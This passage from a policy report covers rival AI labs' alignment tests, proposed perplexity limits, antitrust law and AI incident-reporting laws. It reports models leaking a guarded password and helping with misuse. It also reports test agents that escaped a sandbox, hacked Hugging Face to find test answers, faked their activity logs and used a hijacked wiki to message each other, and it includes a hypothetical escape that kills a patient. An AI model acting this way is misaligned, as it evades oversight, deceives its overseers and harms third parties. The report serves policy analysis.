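| Scheming | Whether a model acts deceptively in scenarios designed to tempt it | o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates overall |

One odd failure occurred in a test where a hidden instruction gave Opus 4 a password to protect. In its written reasoning, the model identified the user's request as a trick and concluded that it should return an empty answer. Instead, it gave an answer that included the password in an explanation of why it wouldn't reveal it.

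Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini for problems such as flattering users, helping with misuse and undermining oversight. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), it found no serious misalignment in any of them, and o3 behaved best. The other three helped with misuse more readily, for example by giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

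The results are not a fair ranking. To test how Claude handled conflicting instructions, OpenAI reused conversations in which people had tried to trick OpenAI's own models, so the attacks were not tailored to Claude. For reasons like this, OpenAI warned against drawing sweeping conclusions. It had also released GPT-5 by the time the results came out, so the comparison was already partly out of date.

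A rival can be a good tester because it has expert staff and established tests, and unlike a small private evaluator, it doesn't depend on the developer's goodwill to stay in business. It might exaggerate a competitor's faults, but when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, each published results that favoured the other. OpenAI reported that Claude did best on conflicting instructions, and Anthropic found that o3 behaved better than its own Opus 4 on most measures, according to a summary of *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*.

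Trust between the companies was limited, however. Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access shortly afterwards in a dispute over its terms of use, according to Briefly's digest of a Techzine article. Thorough testing involves collecting many of a model's answers, which a competitor could also use to improve its own products. That would make a developer even more reluctant to let a rival test an unreleased model.

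OpenAI called the exercise a pilot and suggested ways to make future rounds easier. The companies don't appear to have published a second round. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, but the discussion had moved on to the pace of AI development.

### Capability limits and perplexity

In September 2026, Amodei called on the industry to slow down, and Altman supported him. Anthropic had already written, as quoted in Lawfare, that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. A promise to slow down is hard to verify without a common measure of how advanced each company's models are.

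Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that on 22 November Jakub Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". Under his proposal, developers would not go past a limit until they understood their models' behaviour better and had better tools to monitor it. They would also agree on how to check each other's safety claims.

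Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score means better predictions. If a model gives probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 to the two words that actually come next, its perplexity is 4, the same as if it had guessed each time among four equally likely words.

OpenAI also published perplexity scores for its own models for the first time. The scores fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for the newest models. Ordinary perplexity cannot be lower than 1, the score for predicting every word with complete certainty, so OpenAI must have used a different scale. To compare their models, developers would have to agree on one scale, test on the same text, and keep that text out of their training data, because a model predicts familiar text more easily.

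On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed the idea for the whole industry in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue for limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improved and people became more capable, according to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026). The reason for the limits is that even a well-intentioned system might be beyond human control if nobody could understand it.

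Pachocki's essay did not say where the first limit should be. In a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's post, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh if developers later agree on a numerical limit and let someone else check it. Until they do, OpenAI can support the principle without slowing down.

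Perplexity also has weaknesses as a measure. Two models might predict text equally well, but one might also have spent months learning to program through reinforcement learning (trial and reward) and be able to work alone for a day. A limit on perplexity would treat them the same, so a developer that had reached it could keep improving its model through reinforcement learning, which sometimes teaches models to earn rewards in ways nobody intended. A developer could also game the measure by leaving certain kinds of text out of training, which would make its model slightly worse at predicting the test passages without losing any important skill.

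Perplexity would be a poor limit by itself, but Pachocki's "other measurements" could make up for some of its weaknesses if they included tests of practical work.

### What competition law allows

The main US competition statute, the Sherman Act, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements outright, such as those to fix prices or divide up customers. They judge most other cooperation by the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. On those principles, the exchanges in this field carry very different risks:

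| Exchange between rivals | Legal risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A working jailbreak or signs of a break-in | Low | It helps each company repair its product and reveals little about prices or plans |
| Published safety tests of public models | Low | Customers can see the results and compare products |
| Ways to recognise distillation | Moderate | Each company may block an account by its own decision, but a joint refusal to serve a customer could be an illegal boycott |
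| Abilities and launch dates of unreleased models | High | Companies could use them to coordinate their launches |
| An agreement to delay or limit models | Highest | Customers would get less capable products, or get them later |

The Forum's category of "capabilities of concern" could come close to the fourth row. A warning that models of a certain size can design viruses is useful to every developer. If a company adds that its own unreleased model can do this, it also tells its rivals what it is about to launch.

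Safety is not a complete defence to an antitrust claim. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had barred its members from competing on price because it believed cheap engineering would be dangerous. The Court refused to consider whether competition itself was harmful. AI developers would be making a similar argument if they defended an agreement to slow down on the grounds that racing is unsafe. One contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's panel cited the case as a reason agencies and courts may be unable to weigh safety against lost competition.

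In a September 2026 lawsuit, plaintiffs accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally agreeing to slow development, which could harm paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026). Similar public statements don't by themselves prove an agreement. But OpenAI had revealed its talks with Anthropic and Google less than a week before the lawsuit, and the plaintiffs will presumably want to know what the companies discussed.

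Developers that share information with rivals already have some legal protection. The 2015 law on sharing cyber threats is due to lapse in December 2026, but Representatives Obernolte and Trahan's draft AI bill would extend it through fiscal 2035, ArcaMax reports. Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter stating whether it intends to challenge a specific plan. An older law on joint research reduces the damages that registered ventures can face. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* concludes that developers have more room to cooperate than the debate suggests.

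Developers disagree about whether they need the government's help to cooperate. Amodei asked the government to enable cooperation through a standards body or waivers, while OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said he did not expect to need a waiver (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*). Lehane pointed out that airlines are already allowed to share sensitive information for safety reasons.

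A bill introduced in July 2026, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, would go further than the 2015 law. It would let companies share information about AI security risks and coordinate limited delays or restrictions to reduce them, according to PolicyRisk's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, which lists the bill as introduced but not passed. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before any coordinated action and prove they qualified for the exemption. Price-fixing and boycotts would remain illegal, according to the Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), which names Google among the supporters.

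Opponents suspect that the largest developers want to write rules that keep others out. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller developer Cohere, called their request "a cartel by another name". FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption at the same time. Most experts on the Chamber's panel also opposed an exemption, but many wanted the agencies to issue guidance. One noted that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

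Supporters of the bill reply that legal uncertainty does unseen harm. The International Center for Law & Economics argues that the main harm is that companies narrow or abandon joint projects before they start, possibly including tests of each other's models. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, defend the bill as a way to stop competition law from deterring legitimate work.

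The opponents have the better argument about warnings of jailbreaks and attacks. The Forum's members have exchanged such warnings since 2025 under existing law, and clear guidance would probably settle most remaining doubts. A joint slowdown, however, would require either a law that permits it or a government that sets the limit itself, because the companies would be agreeing to offer customers less.

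The bill would give the Justice Department advance notice of such an agreement, and courts could stop one that harmed competition or made AI less secure. But the bill would also protect the companies' submissions from public disclosure, so customers and smaller rivals might not learn which models the largest developers had agreed to hold back.

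## From voluntary promises to legal duties to inform governments

At first, governments relied on AI developers' promises to warn them of danger. In July 2023 the Biden White House announced eight voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and nine more companies signed over the following year. The European Union, California and New York have since passed laws that make some reporting compulsory. These laws deal mainly with serious harm from AI models and barely restrict developers' choice of investors and customers.

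### The White House commitments

In the second commitment, developers promised to share information with governments and other companies about dangerous or unexpected capabilities, attempts to get around safeguards, and other trust and safety concerns. Other commitments dealt with subjects such as testing, protecting model weights and labelling AI-generated images.

The first seven companies' promises covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4. In September 2023 the White House changed this to models more powerful than the signatory's own best model. A smaller developer's next model could therefore be covered even if it was weaker than GPT-4.

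The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. The White House set no penalty for breaking the commitments and no procedure for checking compliance.

### Scoring the promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 signatories on them, using evidence each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed 76% of the time. The whole team settled the disagreements.

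OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points, or 83.3%. Anthropic scored 80%, Google 76.7% and Microsoft 73.3%, while Apple, which signed last, scored 13.3%. The average was 53%. Eleven companies got no points for protecting model weights.

Four of the indicators concerned information-sharing:

| Indicator | Companies that earned the point | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Belongs to a forum or other mechanism for sharing | 16 | 100% |
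| Shares information with other companies | 9 | 56.3% |
| Belongs to a forum that shares information on risks | 7 | 43.8% |
| Shares non-public information with governments | 2 | 12.5% |

The perfect score in the first row means little because every company earned it by joining a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. The researchers found no evidence that members used the consortium to share risk information with each other or with the government. Most of the seven companies in the third row qualified through the Frontier Model Forum. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the government point, because they had signed testing agreements with the institute.

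Counting only public evidence can make a company look worse than it is. If Google had privately briefed officials on a model's ability to help with biological weapons, it would still have scored zero. The companies had promised to share such information with governments but had not promised to publish that they had done so, and sometimes they may not have been free to publish it. The method can also be too generous, because the agreements that earned OpenAI and Anthropic their point show that a channel existed but not how much either company disclosed through it.

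The scores are also nearly two years old. Google and Microsoft have since signed testing agreements with CAISI, the institute's successor, so they would probably earn the government point today.

### What safety frameworks commit developers to

A developer's safety framework is its written policy for managing catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed 12 of these policies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It scored only what companies promised in writing, whereas Wang and colleagues had looked for evidence of what companies did.

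Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the low scores don't simply reflect impossible standards. The evaluators scored transparency as part of risk governance, where the median was 20% and combining the best existing practices would have earned 75%.

One criterion was whether the company had a senior executive in charge of risk. Anthropic described a similar position in detail and scored 75%. Cohere, G42 and Microsoft mentioned a related role without describing it and scored 25% each. The other eight companies scored zero, so the median was zero.

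Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for important steps, including pausing development. This wording now has legal consequences, because California can fine a large developer that fails to follow its own framework. If a developer promised only to "consider" telling the government about a dangerous capability, it would be hard to show that it had broken that promise.

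The Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation of this kind in February 2026. It alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards its framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk, Fortune (2026) reported. The state's attorney general would have to decide what the framework required before he could show that OpenAI had broken it.

### What the laws require

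The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, was the first such state law in the US. It applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties, such as publishing a safety framework and regularly sending the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

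New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also applies to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). They must register with a new state office by 1 January 2027, the day the law takes effect. The office got its first full-time employee only in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). A similar law in Illinois also takes effect in 2027.

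The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, whose failures could cause large-scale harm. Their developers must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Developers can sign a code of practice to show that they comply, which adds specific deadlines. The law firm Freshfields points out that this duty is separate from the Act's reporting rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices.

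| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of models above the computing threshold | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| What they report | Critical safety incidents | Safety incidents | Serious incidents and possible remedies |
| To whom | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
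| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| What the public learns | An anonymised yearly summary, starting in 2027 | Reports are confidential | The Commission has confirmed one filing but not its date |
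| In force in December 2026 | Yes, since January 2026 | No | Yes, since August 2025 |

The American fines are small for the largest developers. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $1 million every eight minutes. California also requires smaller companies that train frontier models to report incidents, but its fine for failing to report applies only to developers above the revenue threshold.

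The EU can fine a developer far more, and the European Commission can also evaluate models itself and demand information. Under the Act, the Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models was due to begin in August 2026, a year after those developers' duties took effect.

Most countries have nothing comparable. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near-misses.

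### One incident in three jurisdictions

Suppose a large developer discovers at noon on 14 December 2026 that its AI agents have escaped from a test. They have shut down computers at hospitals in California, New York and Germany, and a patient in Germany has died as a result.

Under California's SB 53, this is a critical safety incident because the developer lost control of a frontier model and someone died, even if the death happened outside the state. The developer has until 29 December to send the Office of Emergency Services a short description of the event and explain why it qualifies. If the hospitals are still down and patients are in danger, it also has to warn an appropriate authority, such as the police, by noon on 15 December.

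The developer must also report to the EU's AI Office. If it has signed the code of practice, its first report about a death is due within ten days, by 24 December. The report should include possible corrective measures, and filing it is not an admission of wrongdoing.

New York's law does not yet apply. If the developer discovered the same incident on 14 January 2027, it would have until 17 January to report it to the state.

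None of these reports would automatically become public. California's reports are exempt from public records requests. Officials may pass them to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, but CalMatters (2025) notes that those copies may leave out what companies call trade secrets. The yearly summary will combine incidents and omit names, so a reader might learn that one death occurred but not which developer was responsible.

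Now suppose the agents only stole data and hurt no one. The EU code gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. California's SB 53 probably wouldn't require a report unless the damage exceeded $1 billion or the model deceived the developer in a way that showed a much greater risk of catastrophe. The same gap applies to stolen model weights. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model's weights, SB 53 would not require a report until the theft led to death or injury.

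### The hack California did not count

An incident tested California's law in its first year. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing for hacking ability had escaped onto the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools, apparently in search of the answers to the test. About 700 agents took part, according to Mission Local.

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, this was because nobody died or suffered catastrophic harm, and because the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

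The second reason is doubtful. SB 53 mentions evaluations only in its provision on models that deceive their developer, and it excludes only tests "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, but the agents also faked parts of their activity logs. OpenAI could therefore have had to report the deception if it showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The state may reasonably have decided that it did not, but the official's brief statement does not settle the point.

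OpenAI chose to publish an account of the hack and let outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research investigate. It also set the limits of their inquiry, and the researchers agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had investigated and fixed the problem, or whether its safeguards had worked. A regulator with a legal right to the records would not have had to accept those terms.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the hack. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill would have covered the hack. That bill would have required yearly outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 after OpenAI and others opposed it. OpenAI now wants SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards", according to Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

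It is hard to tell how well developers are obeying the law. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying. California may have received several reports or none, and its first summary is not due until 2027.

OpenAI has filed at least one incident report with the EU, about its agents taking over a disused German wiki in the spring and exchanging messages through it. A Commission spokesperson confirmed the filing but would not say when OpenAI made it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, so outsiders can't judge whether the company reported without undue delay. Mission Local writes that SB 53 did not cover this incident either.

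On 17 November, New York's attorney general announced a dedicated AI unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

### Partnerships the laws leave private

SB 53 contains the most detailed disclosure rules of the American laws in force, but few of them reveal anything about a developer's partners.

| Decision | What a large developer must disclose under SB 53 |
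|---|---|
| Taking money from a foreign government's fund | Nothing |
| Giving a cloud partner the model weights | How it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer, but not which transfers it has authorised |
| Selling to a military | Restrictions that apply to users generally, but not special terms for one customer |
| Giving selected companies a model before the public | A report on the model and its risks, but not who the companies are or why it chose them |
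| Letting an outside body test a model | How far outside evaluators were involved in assessing catastrophic risks |

Anthropic did not have to tell California's government that it was taking money from Qatar, and OpenAI did not have to report that Microsoft's licence had been extended to cover AGI. A developer that bans surveillance in its public usage policy but permits it in a contract with one agency has to include only the public policy in its report.

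California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act also make exceptions for military and other government work. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out lawful activity of the federal government, so that provision would not require a report if a model contributed to many deaths in a lawful military operation. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

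The laws can still affect a partnership indirectly. If a developer promises in its framework to store weights under strict security and then gives them to a partner with weaker protection, California could fine it for breaking the framework. Employees who work on these risks can report such a transfer to the attorney general if they reasonably believe it breaks the law, and the developer may not punish them for reporting it. But the state could not act against a secure transfer to a partner whose aims conflicted with the developer's mission, because it would be enforcing only the developer's security promise.

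This narrow focus is reasonable in that lawmakers wanted evidence about catastrophic risks without having to approve every business deal. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy while trusting companies to design their own precautions. A deal with an investor may never create a catastrophic risk. But the partner often determines who can use a dangerous model and for what, and under the present laws the state would learn of this only after something went wrong.

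### Proposals to make the decisions visible

Several proposals would improve reporting but would not cover partnerships. Strengthening SB 53, as OpenAI has called for, might bring incidents like the Hugging Face hack under the law. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. That would help states with few AI specialists but would not give the public any more information.

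Wang and colleagues propose that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, explaining what they have done to fulfil it. If this proposal had applied to partnerships, OpenAI would have had to explain by September 2026 how it was checking that the Pentagon respected its red lines. It could have described its method without revealing any military operation.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) proposes a broader measure, a public register in which developers would record each consequential decision before acting on it. The record would show who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision, who made it, whether anyone could still reverse it, and what happened afterwards. An independent supervisor would read the full record, and the public would see a summary.

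If a developer decided to put a model on a classified military network, the information might be divided like this:

| The public would see | The supervisor would keep |
|---|---|
| That the developer had made and recorded a decision | The evidence behind it |
| The name of the person responsible | The names of employees who objected |
| Whether anyone had challenged it beforehand | Their objections and the response |
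| What happened afterwards | Details withheld for security, with the reason and time limit made public |

The proposal would also apply to governments and militaries that use frontier models. They could classify the contents of a record but not its existence. Legislatures could enforce this by attaching conditions to the funding they approve.

Such a register would change what outsiders can learn about partnerships. When OpenAI and Microsoft amended their contract in April 2026, OpenAI did not say whether its nonprofit had reviewed the loss of the AGI limit. A register entry would have named the person who approved the change and shown whether anyone objected. Journalists and attorneys general would have known whom to ask, though the entry would not have shown whether the decision was right.

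However, the paper's examples of consequential decisions are mostly technical, such as releasing a model or choosing which tests to run. A developer could argue that accepting an investor is an ordinary financial matter and leave it out of the register. A register would have to list partnerships explicitly to cover them.

### What a register would cost

Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that a register would give away some secrets. If outsiders know who can stop a release, they can pressure those people, and a description of a decision can reveal a weakness. Merely confirming that a classified project exists could help an adversary. Developers would also lose some commercial privacy, because a rival might guess their plans from the timing of an entry.

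Another objection is that people who know their names will be published may choose the option that is easiest to defend instead of the best one. The paper compares this with surgeons who protect their success rates by refusing very sick patients. It proposes judging people on whether they considered the evidence and answered warnings, not simply on whether things turned out well. Even then, no single person may be responsible for a failure, and naming one could let the rest of the company off too lightly.

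The independent supervisor does not exist yet, so for now a developer would write its own entries and decide what counted as consequential, much as developers now grade their own safety frameworks. OpenAI could also bear the fixed costs more easily than a small competitor could. Three of the proposal's authors work on tools for reviewing decisions and could benefit if companies adopted the proposal.

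To address most of these problems, they propose starting with voluntary publication, then adding contracts that let the supervisor stop certain actions, and finally passing a law. The White House commitments give reason to doubt the first step, because the average company had public evidence for only about half of what it promised. Safety frameworks are a more encouraging precedent. Developers began publishing them voluntarily, the documents were inconsistent, and California then made them compulsory for large developers.

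A register limited to partnerships would be cheaper and easier to check. It could list every organisation that receives model weights, pre-release access or a version with reduced safeguards, and every investor above a certain size. Each entry would state the criterion the developer applied and who approved the decision. Prices and technical details could stay private, and a government could delay an entry that would expose an operation. The developer would still choose its partners, but it would have to disclose whom it chose and why.
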